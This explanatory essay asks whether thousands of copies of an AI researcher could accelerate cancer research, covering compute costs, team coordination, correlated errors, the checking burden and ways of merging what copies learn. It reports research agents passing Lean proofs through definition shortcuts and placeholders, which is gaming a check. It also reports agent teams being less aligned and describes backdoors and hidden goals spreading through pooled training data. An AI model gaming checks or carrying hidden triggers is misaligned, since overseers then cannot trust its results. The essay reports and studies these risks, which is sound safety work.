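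Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for computing power in general. In October, Epoch AI found that the amount of new computing power added each quarter was growing about 2.5 times a year. That is slower than the sixfold growth of 2023, but the figure doesn't yet include Nvidia's newest generation of chips, Rubin.

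In the compute interview, Patel assumed that the leading companies' computing power grows four to five times a year, while the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three. The number of AI workers a company can run then grows about tenfold a year, so OpenAI might go from 10 million today to 100 million next year and a billion the year after. He added that today's systems can't yet do whole jobs, so these are workers only in a loose sense. But if he is even roughly right, a leading company that had an AI cancer researcher worth copying could already run far more than ten thousand copies of it.

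Running thousands of copies would mean taking chips away from other uses. Epoch AI estimated in May that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the supply from a model of fixed size was growing only 3.4-fold. In October it found that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers had recently been doubling every month, which would mean a 4,000-fold increase if it lasted a year. Spare capacity also gets used quickly. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August for security reasons, the chips allocated to them fell by 59% in a week, and about 85% of the freed chips went to other models.

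Patel thinks this competition will make computing more expensive as AI improves. He argues that if an H100 could run a human-level software engineer, it should rent for more than $250,000 a year, about 15 times its current price. Prices had already risen by more than 40% since February. He also expects supply to stay tight. He says computing power triples each year because better chips multiply it by 1.4, new factories by 1.2, and AI's growing share of the most advanced factories' output by 1.8. That share can't keep growing for long, because AI will soon be using almost all of the output. Computing power would then grow by only about 1.7 times a year.

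A cancer company would then have to outbid companies that use the same chips to write software. Even an excellent copied biologist worth $150,000 a year would lose the chips to a copied engineer worth $250,000. But Patel may be overestimating the price, because he assumes that millions of new engineers would barely lower the value of each one. Economists usually find this with skilled immigration, but he admits that it might not hold for such a large and sudden increase. He also notes that forecasts of scarcity have often been wrong. Dylan Patel's figures are lower. He thinks the leading companies would have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt to get most of the world's computing by 2028, roughly two to four times the current cost.

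Better algorithms would eventually make up for even the larger increase. If they keep cutting the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, a 15-fold rise in chip prices would delay cheap copies by about two and a half years.

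## Dividing research among many copies

A company that can pay for ten thousand copies of its cancer specialist still has to decide what each one should do. The simplest plan is to give them all the same problem and keep the best answer. This suits problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to recognize, such as proving a theorem or finding a molecule that binds to a particular protein.

The company could also split a problem into parts. Forty copies could each review what biologists know about resistance to a different drug, without waiting for one another. Splitting works badly when each step depends on the result of the one before, as in most single experiments.

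If nobody knows in advance how to divide the work, a lead agent can assign some of it, review the results, and then decide what to assign next. Using lead agents also limits communication. Ten thousand copies form about 50 million pairs, far too many for every copy to talk to every other. But if each leader handles ten agents, 1,111 leaders in four layers can connect them all. The drawback is that the leaders at the top see only summaries of summaries.

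When nobody knows which approach will work, the company could start each copy in a different direction. *SwarmResearch* (2026) combines this with a lead agent that manages up to 25 explorers. The lead agent is instructed to keep a variety of ideas going, but never to tell an explorer which idea to work on.

### How often repeated attempts succeed

Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of solving a problem, and the copies succeed or fail independently. All *N* copies fail with probability 0.99^*N*, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99^*N*. For 100 copies, that is 63%.

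Now suppose that half of all problems can't be solved by any copy, perhaps because the copies all share a mistaken belief, and that each copy has a 2% chance of solving each of the rest. A single copy still solves 1% of problems on average. But 100 copies succeed only 43% of the time, and adding more copies can never raise that above 50%. The table gives a more extreme example.

| Copies | 1% chance on every problem | Half the problems impossible, 2% chance on the rest | 90% impossible, 10% chance on the rest |
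|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% | 7% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% | 10% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 50% | 10% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 50% | 10% |

The three cases are hard to tell apart with one copy, or even ten, so tests of small teams can easily miss a shared blind spot that would waste most of a large team. For example, OpenAI's model solved about 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems it tried. If it had an independent 9% chance on every problem, ten attempts at each would solve 61% of them. If it could never solve the other 91%, more attempts would add nothing. The actual result would probably fall between these two, since some problems are harder than others.

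Repeated attempts also need a good checker. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If 100 copies each give an answer and only one is right, the checker accepts that one and about five wrong ones. If no copy can solve the problem, the checker would accept about 500 wrong answers from 10,000 attempts.

### Experiments with teams

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, covering 260 combinations of model, team and task. In the first kind of team, the agents worked separately and the system joined their answers together. The second kind had a leader, the third had agents debate each other, and the fourth combined a leader with debate.

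The results depended largely on whether the task could be split into parts. In financial analysis, one agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings, and teams with a leader scored 63%, compared with 35% for a single agent. On crafting tasks in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than one agent, by 39% to 70%. To make a single item, a team might have one agent look up the recipe, another check the inventory, and a third do the crafting, although one agent could do the whole job in three steps. Averaged over all the tasks, teams did about as well as single agents.

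Teams also tended to do worse on tasks that one agent could already complete more than about 45% of the time. That matters little for cancer research, where a single copy would usually fail to solve the interesting problems.

Communication overhead is more worrying. According to a formula Kim and colleagues fitted to their results, doubling the number of agents roughly triples the total number of turns they take. They concluded that on a fixed budget, teams of more than three or four agents leave each agent too little to think with. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a somewhat higher limit for teams building web applications. Tokens used per agent were lowest at about eight agents and rose after that.

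I don't think these results rule out teams of thousands, because they come from a different situation.

Kim and colleagues gave each team the same total token budget as a single agent, an average of only 4,800 tokens per attempt. A company that adds copies also adds computing power, and one AI cancer researcher might use 10 million tokens a day. The study shows that dividing a small budget is often wasteful, but it doesn't show whether a larger one would produce more research. Its models also date from 2025 or earlier, and its largest teams had nine agents.

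*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes two cases in which much larger teams have since done important work in mathematics. In August 2026, before the full proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an Anthropic model proved that more than 66% of the zeros in question lie where Riemann predicted. The previous record was about 42%. The model generated more than 600 initial ideas and coordinated about 60 other agents. For OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and wrote about 130 billion tokens.

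The cancer argument also involves ten thousand copies, and a company can clearly put that many agents to work on one problem and get a result. But without a comparison run of 100 or 1,000 agents, we can't tell how much the extra agents added or estimate the parallel exponent.

### How copies go wrong together

A materials science experiment shows how Sutskever's worry about copies that think alike can come true. In *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery*, Jihan Kim (2026) ran sixteen separate sessions of one agent on the same open-ended problem. In each session, the agent had a week to search a database of 12,499 metal–organic frameworks, which are porous crystals, for the one that could store and release the most methane.

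The agents reported screening from 106 to 5,006 structures, and no two began with the same five actions. Even so, they mostly found the same leading candidates. A separate calculation supported their choices, since each of its nine best structures appeared in at least one agent's report. Agreement between agents that worked so differently can look like proof that the answer is right.

But fifteen of the sixteen agents also named the same wrong winner. The real crystal has charged clusters between its layers, but the database entry left them out, and the resulting gaps looked like room for methane. At least ten agents recorded oddities in the structure, such as its low density, but treated them as explanations for its excellent performance. One agent worked out that the structure had an unbalanced electric charge, then balanced it with chemical groups that weren't in the file. The sixteenth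 agent avoided the mistake only because it never examined that entry.

Kim had required half of the agents to pass a set of checks, which included rerunning their final calculation. All eight reran it, as did one of the other eight, but this didn't help because the error was in the data. More copies would have made the wrong answer look more certain, though a few of them might have noticed the problem. Fifteen out of fifteen failed to notice it, but by a standard calculation, a new copy could still have up to an 18% chance of doing so. A company that went with the majority would ignore the few copies that noticed.

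Copies often choose the same methods, too. *Athanor* (2026) describes four agents that worked together on improving a language model's training. Within an hour, all four had chosen the same collection of reasoning examples as their main source of data, without testing it against any other. They looked at only 43 of the 447 datasets available. At hour 36, one agent noticed how much the team depended on this collection and trained a new model on other data. The new model scored about 55, while the team's best was near 62, so the agent dropped it. The first choice may have been right, or a day and a half of refinements may have given it a lead that a new approach couldn't close.

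Agreement on a method isn't always a problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), teams of five Claude agents tried to fix ten faults in smaller language models, such as deceiving users or agreeing with their mistakes. Of the agents' methods for stopping a model from agreeing with mistakes, 98% trained it on better answers that it had written itself. Yet the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which experienced researchers had proposed one. The comparison favors the AI somewhat, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

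Shared errors are a bigger problem when the copies check one another's work. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges were equivalent to only about 3.5 independent ones, because they tended to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to two or slightly more independent judges, and that the panel did no better than its best member.

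A standard formula shows what this could mean for a large number of copies. If ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, then *n* judges are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. As *n* grows, this approaches 1/ρ. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, two judges that differed only in the random numbers used in their training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39. At that level, even ten thousand judges would be worth fewer than three. This is only an illustration, because the studies tested judgments about text, where people often disagree as well. Copies that check a statistical analysis might make fewer mistakes in common.

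The evidence for even more uniformity in creative writing is weaker than it looks. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. However, time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. They were re-examining an earlier study that counted two answers as alike if their similarity score passed a threshold. Between 20% and 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas also passed it, because they answered the same question. The pairs in the earlier study passed two or three times as often, so some real uniformity probably remains, but nobody had collected human answers for comparison.

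Copies share flaws in their behavior as well as in their knowledge. Anthropic has found that teams of agents can be more effective than single agents but less aligned with what people want.

### Making the copies differ

The easiest way to make copies differ is to vary their instructions. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made models' answers more varied. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested whether varied instructions also lead to better research. The research problem was how to train a strong model when the only available labels come from a weaker one. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on correct labels.

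Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude then worked on the problem for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. Each copy began with a different, deliberately vague research direction to keep the copies from pursuing near-identical ideas, according to Anthropic's *automated alignment researchers*. Nine copies without assigned directions soon concentrated on a few approaches, improved more slowly, and finished with a lower score.

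When the team tried one of the best ideas on a larger model with Anthropic's production systems, it made no clear difference. The copies could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which probably inflated their score. The team didn't test one copy working alone for the same 800 hours, so the experiment doesn't show how much the other eight added.

Chen and colleagues found no such benefit from variety when they gave five agents different directions written by human researchers. This may be because the published methods for their problems already worked fairly well, so the obvious approach was a good one. The known methods for Wen and colleagues' problem were poor, so a team that all started with them had more to improve. If this explanation is right, varied instructions would help most with the cancers that researchers can't treat using current ideas.

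It also helps to compare the copies' progress partway through. Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026), in *Fork-and-Flush*, ran one agent eight times on the same programming problem. The runs got stuck at scores ranging from 68 to 100, and each mostly kept refining the kind of solution it had found early on. The researchers then compared three ways of spending the same budget on 13 research and engineering tasks:

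- One long run scored 0.47 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- The best of four separate runs, each with a quarter of the budget, scored 0.54.
- A run that periodically split into four, kept the best branch, and continued from there scored 0.78.

Each new branch in the third method kept the files from earlier work but started with an empty conversation. Cai and colleagues call this forking, although the agent's weights never changed. On 11 of the tasks, branching without clearing the conversation scored 0.57, and doing both scored 0.71. A fresh copy seems useful partly because it starts without the reasoning that got its predecessor stuck. But the method needs a quick, reliable score to choose the best branch, which a cancer laboratory rarely has.

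Copies can also share their findings very easily. Chen and colleagues' agents posted their results and code to a forum. On one problem, removing the forum cut the improvement from 23.3% to 17.1% of the maximum possible, although each figure comes from a single run. Wen and colleagues got the best results by putting all findings directly into each copy's workspace, so the copies could browse them instead of having to search. Easy sharing risks making the copies more alike, because they can all see which method is ahead.

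Real forks might differ more, since one could spend a year on leukaemia and another on lung tumours that resist treatment. These team experiments provide no direct evidence about this, because their agents all had fixed weights. The results from judges that differed only in random numbers suggest that a small change in training isn't enough. A year of different work is a much larger change, but the forks would still share any mistakes they learned before they separated.

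Using models from several companies might also help. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the average error correlation between different models was 0.24. By the formula above, that would raise the limit from fewer than three independent judges to about four. But the cancer company would then have to train a specialist from each model, and it would lose some of the savings from copying just one.

### The work of checking

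However the copies divide the work, someone has to check which of their results are right. Two researchers at Purdue University ran into this problem in the experiment behind *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*. They gave groups of ordinary coding agents a description of a topic or field, access to papers and software, and instructions to keep making progress. They supplied no scientific ideas, and the agents chose their own problems. A new agent with no memory of the work had to review every result.

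The agents ran on one computer, using subscriptions that cost $800 a month. Paying per token would have cost more than $15,000 for the first four weeks. Thousands of agents took part over all the runs. In five areas of optimization theory and physical science, they produced material for 45 possible papers, including 22 complete drafts. Most of the claimed results are modest, but one draft claims to disprove a published conjecture. In a sixth area, catalysis, which is probably the closest of the six to cancer research, the agents produced only proposals for eight programmes of laboratory experiments, and nobody has run them.

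The two researchers checked only part of the material and found no major scientific error in that part. They estimated that a full review would take one person about 160 working days, at three days for each paper or programme. The agents had produced all of the material in a few weeks, and spent much of that time waiting for their usage limits to reset.

Unreviewed papers are a poor measure of progress. In another project the paper describes, an AI system screened 700 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and flagged 212 possible solutions. Of the 200 graded, 63 were correct and only 13 were meaningful. If ten thousand copies each wrote one paper a month, and each paper took a person three days to review, the cancer company would need about 1,500 full-time reviewers.

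Scientists who use AI in more ordinary ways already put a lot of time into checking its work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports some results from a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Among those who work faster with AI, 46% lose more than a quarter of the time saved to checking its output. Many of them still save a useful amount of time, but a scientist with an AI assistant can usually read everything it writes, and nobody could do that for ten thousand copies.

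Mathematics has a good solution to this problem, because researchers can write a proof as code for a proof assistant such as Lean, and a small program then checks every step. After OpenAI's agents found the Navier–Stokes proof, translating it into Lean and checking it took only 17 more hours. A person or another agent still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

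AI systems sometimes exploit this gap. In one group of research agents, 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed because of a shortcut in a definition. In another study, an audit rejected 19 of 44 proofs because they used a placeholder that makes Lean assume the result. Lean can list a proof's assumptions, which exposes the placeholder, but someone has to read the definitions to find a shortcut.

No program can check a claim about a tumour in the same way. Agents can rerun the statistics and compare a paper's claims with its data, which human reviewers rarely have time to do. One agent tried to reproduce calculations from 111 published physics papers and raised substantial concerns about roughly two fifths of them. But rerunning a calculation wouldn't have caught the missing clusters in Kim's database. The agents would have had to compare the entry with the published crystal structure. Many claims in cancer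 research can't be checked without a new experiment.

AI reviewers can still catch many errors. The Purdue agents first reported certifying results for 269 of 289 test problems. Other agents later audited the work and found that the first group's checking program had accepted invalid steps, and only 188 of the results survived. After repairs and a new run, the total was 203. Agents found every error the two researchers know of, before any person had looked at the work. Human reviewers also miss errors, and in controlled trials they found only a quarter to a third of those that experimenters had planted in manuscripts.

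The Purdue researchers suggest that experts should check a random sample of the results that AI reviewers accept, and publish the error rate. The sample doesn't have to grow with the number of copies, which would make checking much more manageable. If experts checked 300 papers and found no errors, they could be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of all the accepted papers were wrong. At three days per paper, that would take four people about a year. But if there were 10,000 papers, as many as 100 could still be wrong, and the experts wouldn't know which ones.

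## Combining what the copies learn

A biologist who spends a year finding out why some lung tumours resist a drug can pass on only part of what she learns to her colleagues, slowly, through papers and talks. If AI researchers could pass on everything they learned to each other, then after one year each of ten thousand copies would have the benefit of ten thousand years of work.

Without some way to combine what they learn, the cancer company's copies would each get better at their jobs separately, or not at all.

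Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* makes the most ambitious case for merging. Patel imagines a Google run by an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. This "mega-Sundar" constantly sends out specialized copies of itself and reabsorbs what they learn from every customer conversation and engineering decision, whereas the human Pichai gets filtered reports. Patel argues that people spend years or decades learning what others already know because knowledge can't be copied directly from one brain to another. He was only 25% sure that real AI firms would work roughly like this.

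Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped invent the standard way of training neural networks, has long made the technical argument for this. In the abstract of a lecture, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Hinton, 2023), he considers brain-like computers, in which what a system learns depends on the quirks of its own hardware. Such a system can pass on its knowledge only by having another imitate its outputs, which he calls slow and painful. Identical digital models can instead share what they learn by averaging the changes to their weights. In the abstract of the 2025 version, on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, he says this gives them an advantage over people of a factor of millions.

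MIT Sloan quotes Hinton as saying that whenever one model learns anything, "all the others know it". This fairly describes how companies train a model, but not how the leading models work after release, when their weights are frozen.

### Shared notes and skill libraries

The simplest way for the copies to share knowledge is to use one set of files. Each copy writes down what it has learned, and the others search the files when they need something. The files can also include a *skill library*, a collection of instructions and programs that any copy can add to or use.

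The copies could partly get around Patel's objection that no sequence of notes could teach a beginner the saxophone by sharing programs. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies that with enough attempts and the right equipment, he could write a program that makes a robot play the saxophone almost perfectly. The model itself still couldn't play, but that wouldn't matter to the cancer company. If one copy wrote a program that recognized macrophages on a particular laboratory's slides, all the others could run it.

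Sharing notes worked very well in a small experiment that *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026) describes. Ten agents answered the same questions in different orders, and each could see the others' successful attempts and the rules drawn from their work. After 50 questions each, they reached a success rate of 0.62. A single agent with the same kind of memory needed 500 questions to do as well. Another agent's experience was therefore about as useful as an agent's own. Sharing it cut the time needed to a tenth but didn't reduce the total work, since both approaches took 500 attempts.

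The files can also outlast the model that wrote them. *EpiCon* (2026) describes a bank of text and images that agents built on different models can use and update. *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (2026) proposes storing full records of what agents did, so that an agent can search for a situation like its own and see what another agent tried.

Shared files stop working well when they contain too much. In *Gym-Anything* (2026), agents working in parallel set up 200 software applications for other agents to practise on, and wrote notes about what failed and what fixed it. The notes on particular applications grew so long that later agents missed important details. The developers then added an agent that regularly summarized the notes and moved common lessons into a general file.

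Summaries also lose information. Patel complains that a coding agent will often undo a hard-won improvement after summarizing its session, because the summary left out the reason for the change. Mowshowitz suggests writing the reason next to the code, as a programmer would. That would probably help with code, but most laboratory knowledge has no such obvious place to record it.

The cancer company would have much more to store. If ten thousand copies each wrote 5,000 tokens of notes a day, each day's notes would fill a million-token context 50 times. Most of the notes would be irrelevant to any one copy. *Prosaic Continual Learning* points out that good notes are also hard to write, because the model has to work out what a fresh instance wouldn't already know and how that instance will interpret them.

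Patel expects future copies to exchange their internal numbers directly, with almost no misunderstanding. In a footnote, he considers the opposite possibility, that a narrow channel may help because it forces the sender to compress information into an insight.

### Training the next model on the records

The company could train its next model on records of what the copies did, instead of making every copy search the files. In *AI 2027*, as Kokotajlo summarizes it in Mowshowitz's post, a company does this every week and eventually every day, and a growing share of the data comes from real jobs. Kokotajlo considers this a clumsy early method that better ones would replace.

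In *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, the blogger nathom gives the example of Anthropic adding successful sessions of its coding agent to the training of a new model each month. nathom thinks this might produce very powerful coding agents, but doesn't count it as continual learning.

An experiment at the Chinese video company Kuaishou shows how much this kind of training can lose. In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained six specialists from one model, for skills such as following instructions, interpreting images, general reasoning and carrying out business tasks. They then tried different methods of combining all six into one model of the same size. The original model scored 70.1 on average, and the specialists averaged 73.7 in their own fields. The researchers measured what share of this 3.6-point gain each method recovered.

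Training the original model on the specialists' correct answers recovered only 10.7% of the gain. It also lowered scores for business tasks from 72.9 to 70.7 and for general reasoning by about a point. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) calls this kind of interference a *see-saw effect*, in which improving one skill makes another worse.

Pooled data worked better in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026), where Chang, Wu and colleagues at the retailer JD.com trained a single model on material from five fields, including science questions, documents and the use of computer screens. Its average score rose from 58.1 to 65.9. Specialist models, each tested in its own field, averaged 70.9, so the pooled model achieved about 61% of the specialists' gain. Much of its improvement came from using computer screens, where the original model was very weak. The pooled model did worse than the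 specialist in every field.

Real records would be messier than either set of training data, because they would include the copies' mistakes. A model trained on errors it made confidently may repeat them with even more confidence. The company would do better to train the next model only on conclusions that somebody had checked. But checking is slow in cancer research, so that model might have to learn from last year's results.

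### Distilling many specialists into one

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, suggested another way to pool experience in a conversation that Patel reports in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Agents would do jobs and bring what they learned back to a "hive mind" model. That model would regularly *distil* the agents, meaning it would be trained to behave as each of them does in its own field. The agents could be quite specialized, sharing a core of abilities and having whatever others their jobs required.

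The version that Liang's and Chang's teams used works like the self-distillation described earlier, except that the teacher is a specialist instead of the same model with a hint. The central model writes its own answer to a question, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards those of the specialist for that field. This corrects the mistakes the central model actually makes, which training on a specialist's finished answers wouldn't do.

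In Liang and colleagues' experiment, a basic version recovered just 30% of the gain, and performance on business tasks again got worse. The main difficulty was that the specialists had changed a lot since they split from the original model. For general reasoning, only 69% of the original's 32 most likely next tokens were also in the specialist's top 32. When a teacher's and student's predictions differ this much, the student has trouble using the corrections.

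The researchers made four changes:

- They started from the average of the original model's weights and all six specialists' weights, which raised the agreement between teacher and student by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points.
- They chose questions that a specialist answered correctly and the original model got wrong.
- They gave every specialist equal influence, however long its answers were.
- They used a frozen copy of the starting model as a seventh teacher, to keep the central model from drifting too far.

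Together, these changes raised the recovery to 91.3%. A short second round of training on the skills that lagged behind raised it to 97.0%. A small see-saw effect remained. In the second round, general reasoning rose from 76.8 to 78.9, while business understanding and another kind of reasoning each fell by a little under a point.

This is the best evidence so far for the merging step in Patel's argument, because six fairly different skills ended up in one model with little interference. But the total gain was only 3.6 points, and most of the tests were internal, so outsiders can't examine them. The specialists also shared a design and a starting point, and a program or another AI model could grade their answers.

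The cancer company would have to find questions that bring out what each fork has learned. That is easy if a fork has learned to identify a type of cell, but hard if it has learned which experiments aren't worth doing. It would also need a lot of them. The main training round used roughly 5,800 new questions per specialist. At that rate, ten thousand forks would need 58 million, although forks with similar jobs could probably share.

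Distillation is a form of imitation, which Hinton called slow and painful. It works quickly here because the specialist gives its probabilities for at least 32 possible tokens at every point in an answer, while a human teacher can only say one word at a time.

### Averaging updates among identical copies

In Hinton's own method, the copies start with identical weights and learn from different data. Each works out how it would like to change its weights, and then all of them make the average change. If *w* is the list of weights, *g*ᵢ the gradient that copy *i* computes from its own data, and η the size of the step, then every copy moves to

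*w* − η (*g*₁ + … + *g*_N) / *N*.

The copies all make the same change, so they stay identical. In the interview excerpt *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* (CEOInterviews), Hinton says that copies with a trillion connections would exchange about a trillion bits each time. A 10-gigabit-per-second network link could carry that in under two minutes.

We know the mathematics of averaging copies' updates works because companies train models in much the same way. Liang and colleagues' central model learned from batches of at least 256 questions. Averaging the updates from a batch on one cluster gives the same result as having identical copies answer one question each and then averaging their updates. This is weaker evidence about researchers who spend months in different laboratories, because ordinary training uses short examples and frequent updates.

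The copies also have to keep exchanging updates so that their weights stay identical, which means they can't work independently for a year and then share everything at once. Having identical weights removes the variety that might help them avoid shared mistakes.

Averaging works best for lessons that many copies learn. If 3,000 copies out of 10,000 find that a common test gives false positives, the average update will reflect it strongly. An update from a copy that discovers something alone gets a weight of only one ten-thousandth, even though in research such discoveries may be more valuable than the lessons many copies share.

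### Averaging the weights of forks

The company could instead let its forks learn separately for a while and then average their finished weights. If θ₁ to θ_K are the weights of *K* forks, the merged model has weights

(θ₁ + … + θ_K) / *K*.

Averaging the forks' weights takes minutes and needs no training data. But two forks can learn the same ability with different weights, and their average may lack that ability. Suppose a toy model multiplies its input by one weight and then by a second. One fork has learned the weights 2 and 3, and another has learned −2 and −3, so both multiply their input by 6. Their average has the weights 0 and 0, so it turns every input into zero.

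Forks of a large model start from the same weights and usually stay much closer together than this. The table compares how much of the specialists' average gain each method recovered in the two experiments. The percentages for Chang and colleagues come from the average scores they report.

| Method | Liang and colleagues | Chang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training on pooled data or correct answers | 11% | 61% |
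| Merging weights equally | 24% | 74% |
| Best method of merging weights | 42% | 81% |
| Basic distillation | 30% | 66% |
| Merging weights, then distillation | 97% | 91% |

Merging weights did much better in Chang and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because their specialists had more in common. Two of the five had trained on material from several fields before specializing. Liang and colleagues attribute the poor results in their own experiment to how far the specialists had drifted.

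A merged model can also be worse than one of the models it combines. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the equal merge averaged 67.6 across all five fields, while the document specialist alone averaged 68.4. After a short distillation, the model that started from the merge scored 69.8 and the one that started from the document specialist scored 69.7. Most of the benefit of having five specialists therefore came from using them as teachers, and averaging their weights gave the central model a good starting point, but not the only one.

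This suggests that the company should merge its forks fairly often, though not every day, because they would have learned too little to contribute much. After a year, they may be too far apart to average. The company could track how often the forks agree on likely next tokens, as Liang and colleagues did, and merge before agreement gets too low. Merging would also restore the shared weights that make copies cheap to run.

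The drawback of merging is that it makes the copies think alike again. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel expects AI minds to become more diverse as they learn from different experience, but frequent merging would undo that. The company might keep a few groups of copies permanently separate and let them exchange only written results, much as rival laboratories do now.

### Contamination

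In his 2025 interview with Patel, Richard Sutton said he didn't know whether an AI that gets more computing power would do better to think harder or to send a copy of itself to learn about something on the other side of the planet. He also wondered whether the original could merge with the copy afterwards, or whether the copy would have changed too much.

Sutton's main worry was corruption. A mind that could absorb information from anywhere would become more and more powerful, but he warned that "you can lose your mind this way". In his example, a copy has studied Indonesia and the original reads in everything the copy has learned. That material might contain viruses or hidden goals that change or even destroy the original. He expected this to become a big concern for AI security.

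Other writers have described versions of the same problem. Patel asks in *8 Predictions* how a company that pools lessons from its users would stop some users from planting *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that appear only on a certain cue. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that goals and values might spread between instances through shared memory or through training.

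There is now some experimental evidence for part of this. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on examples designed to give them an unwanted trait. The examples had little or no effect on their own. When the researchers mixed in clean examples of the same kind, the models learned the trait but showed it mainly when a particular cue was present. This is surprising, because one would normally expect clean examples to dilute the effect of the others. The researchers attribute the result to the contrast that the clean examples provide, which teaches the model to connect the trait with the cue.

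This matters for the cancer company because pooling mixes each copy's records with thousands of others. A reviewer might test one copy's records, find them harmless and approve them, although they would have a different effect in the mixture. The company would have to test the merged model as well, but a backdoor is hard to find without knowing the cue. The effect doesn't happen with every mixture, and Clarke and colleagues studied models far smaller than frontier models. The effect also falls far short of the takeover of a mind that Sutton described.

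Honest mistakes are probably a more common danger. In Kim's materials experiment, fifteen of sixteen agents chose the same wrong crystal because of an error in the database. If the agents had recorded that conclusion in shared notes, someone could later have found and deleted it. If it had been trained into the next model's weights, nobody could simply have deleted it, and all the copies would have started with the same false belief.

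The company does have one protection that people lack, because it can keep the old weights, test the merged model against them, and restore them if something is wrong. This works well for faults that show up within days, but not for a subtly wrong idea about tumour biology that nobody notices for three years.

### How much more a million copies would learn

Even if merging works perfectly, later copies may add little. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel imagines AI consultants that learn from their jobs. The first 1,000 each learn a great deal, the next 1,000 add less, and he doubts that the millionth sees anything very important that the other 999,999 missed. He suggests that total learning might follow a power law in the number of copies, but gives no exponent.

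Suppose, as an illustration, that learning grows as the number of copies to the power 0.3. Going from 1,000 copies to 1,000,000 then multiplies it by 1,000^0.3, or about 8. Each copy contributes less than 1% as much on average as it did in the smaller group. The result depends heavily on the exponent:

| Exponent | Effect of going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 copies | Copies needed to double the learning |
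|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 times as much | 1,024 times as many |
| 0.3 | 8 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 32 times | 4 times |
| 0.7 | 126 times | 2.7 times |

This exponent differs from λ, which describes how much research the copies produce. A thousand copies could do a thousand times as much useful work while all learning the same lessons from it.

Patel initially argued that diminishing returns would keep the first company with continual learning from pulling far ahead of its competitors. Later, in *8 Predictions*, he expected the leader's advantage to grow, because the best model would get the most work and therefore learn the most. With an exponent of 0.3, a company with ten times as many copies as its rival learns only about twice as much. That is a useful lead, but it would keep growing only if the better model kept attracting a much larger share of the work.

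Returns may diminish more slowly in cancer research than in consulting, because rare observations can matter a lot. Suppose that one project in 100,000 reveals an unexpected weakness in a type of tumour. If 1,000 copies each finish one project, there is about a 1% chance that any of them sees it. With a million copies, about ten would see it. But averaging the updates of all million copies would give those ten a combined weight of one in 100,000, so the discovery would probably reach the other copies only if somebody wrote it down.

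## Turning more researchers into cancer treatments

What ten thousand copies of a specialist learn about tumours helps patients only once someone turns it into a treatment. Most new cancer treatments are drugs, and a successful one takes about eleven years from the first laboratory tests to approval. More researchers can shorten only part of that time. They might also find drugs that work more often, which would probably help patients more than faster development would.

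### From an idea to an approved drug

Work on a new cancer drug usually starts with a *target*, often a protein that a tumour needs in order to grow. Chemists search for a compound that acts on the target, and biologists test it on cells and animals to see whether it slows tumours and how toxic it is. In the United States, the company developing the drug then asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to give it to people. According to *Regulatory challenges and current policy for cardiotoxicity detection in oncology drug development*, the FDA has 30 days to review this application and can block the trial if it sees a safety problem.

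Human trials come in three phases. Phase 1 looks for a safe dose, phase 2 tests whether the drug seems to work, and phase 3 compares it with the usual treatment in more patients. If phase 3 goes well, the company applies for approval.

The times and success rates below are for cancer drugs and come from *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024), which used data from 2000 to 2018. The last two columns are a rough guide to what better thinking could speed up.

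| Stage | Time until the next stage | Drugs that go on | Thinking can shorten | Has to wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell and animal tests | 31 months | 68% | Choosing the compound, planning the tests | Cells and tumours grow, animals show side effects |
| Phase 1 | 19 months | 62% | Choosing the doses to try | Patients join, side effects appear |
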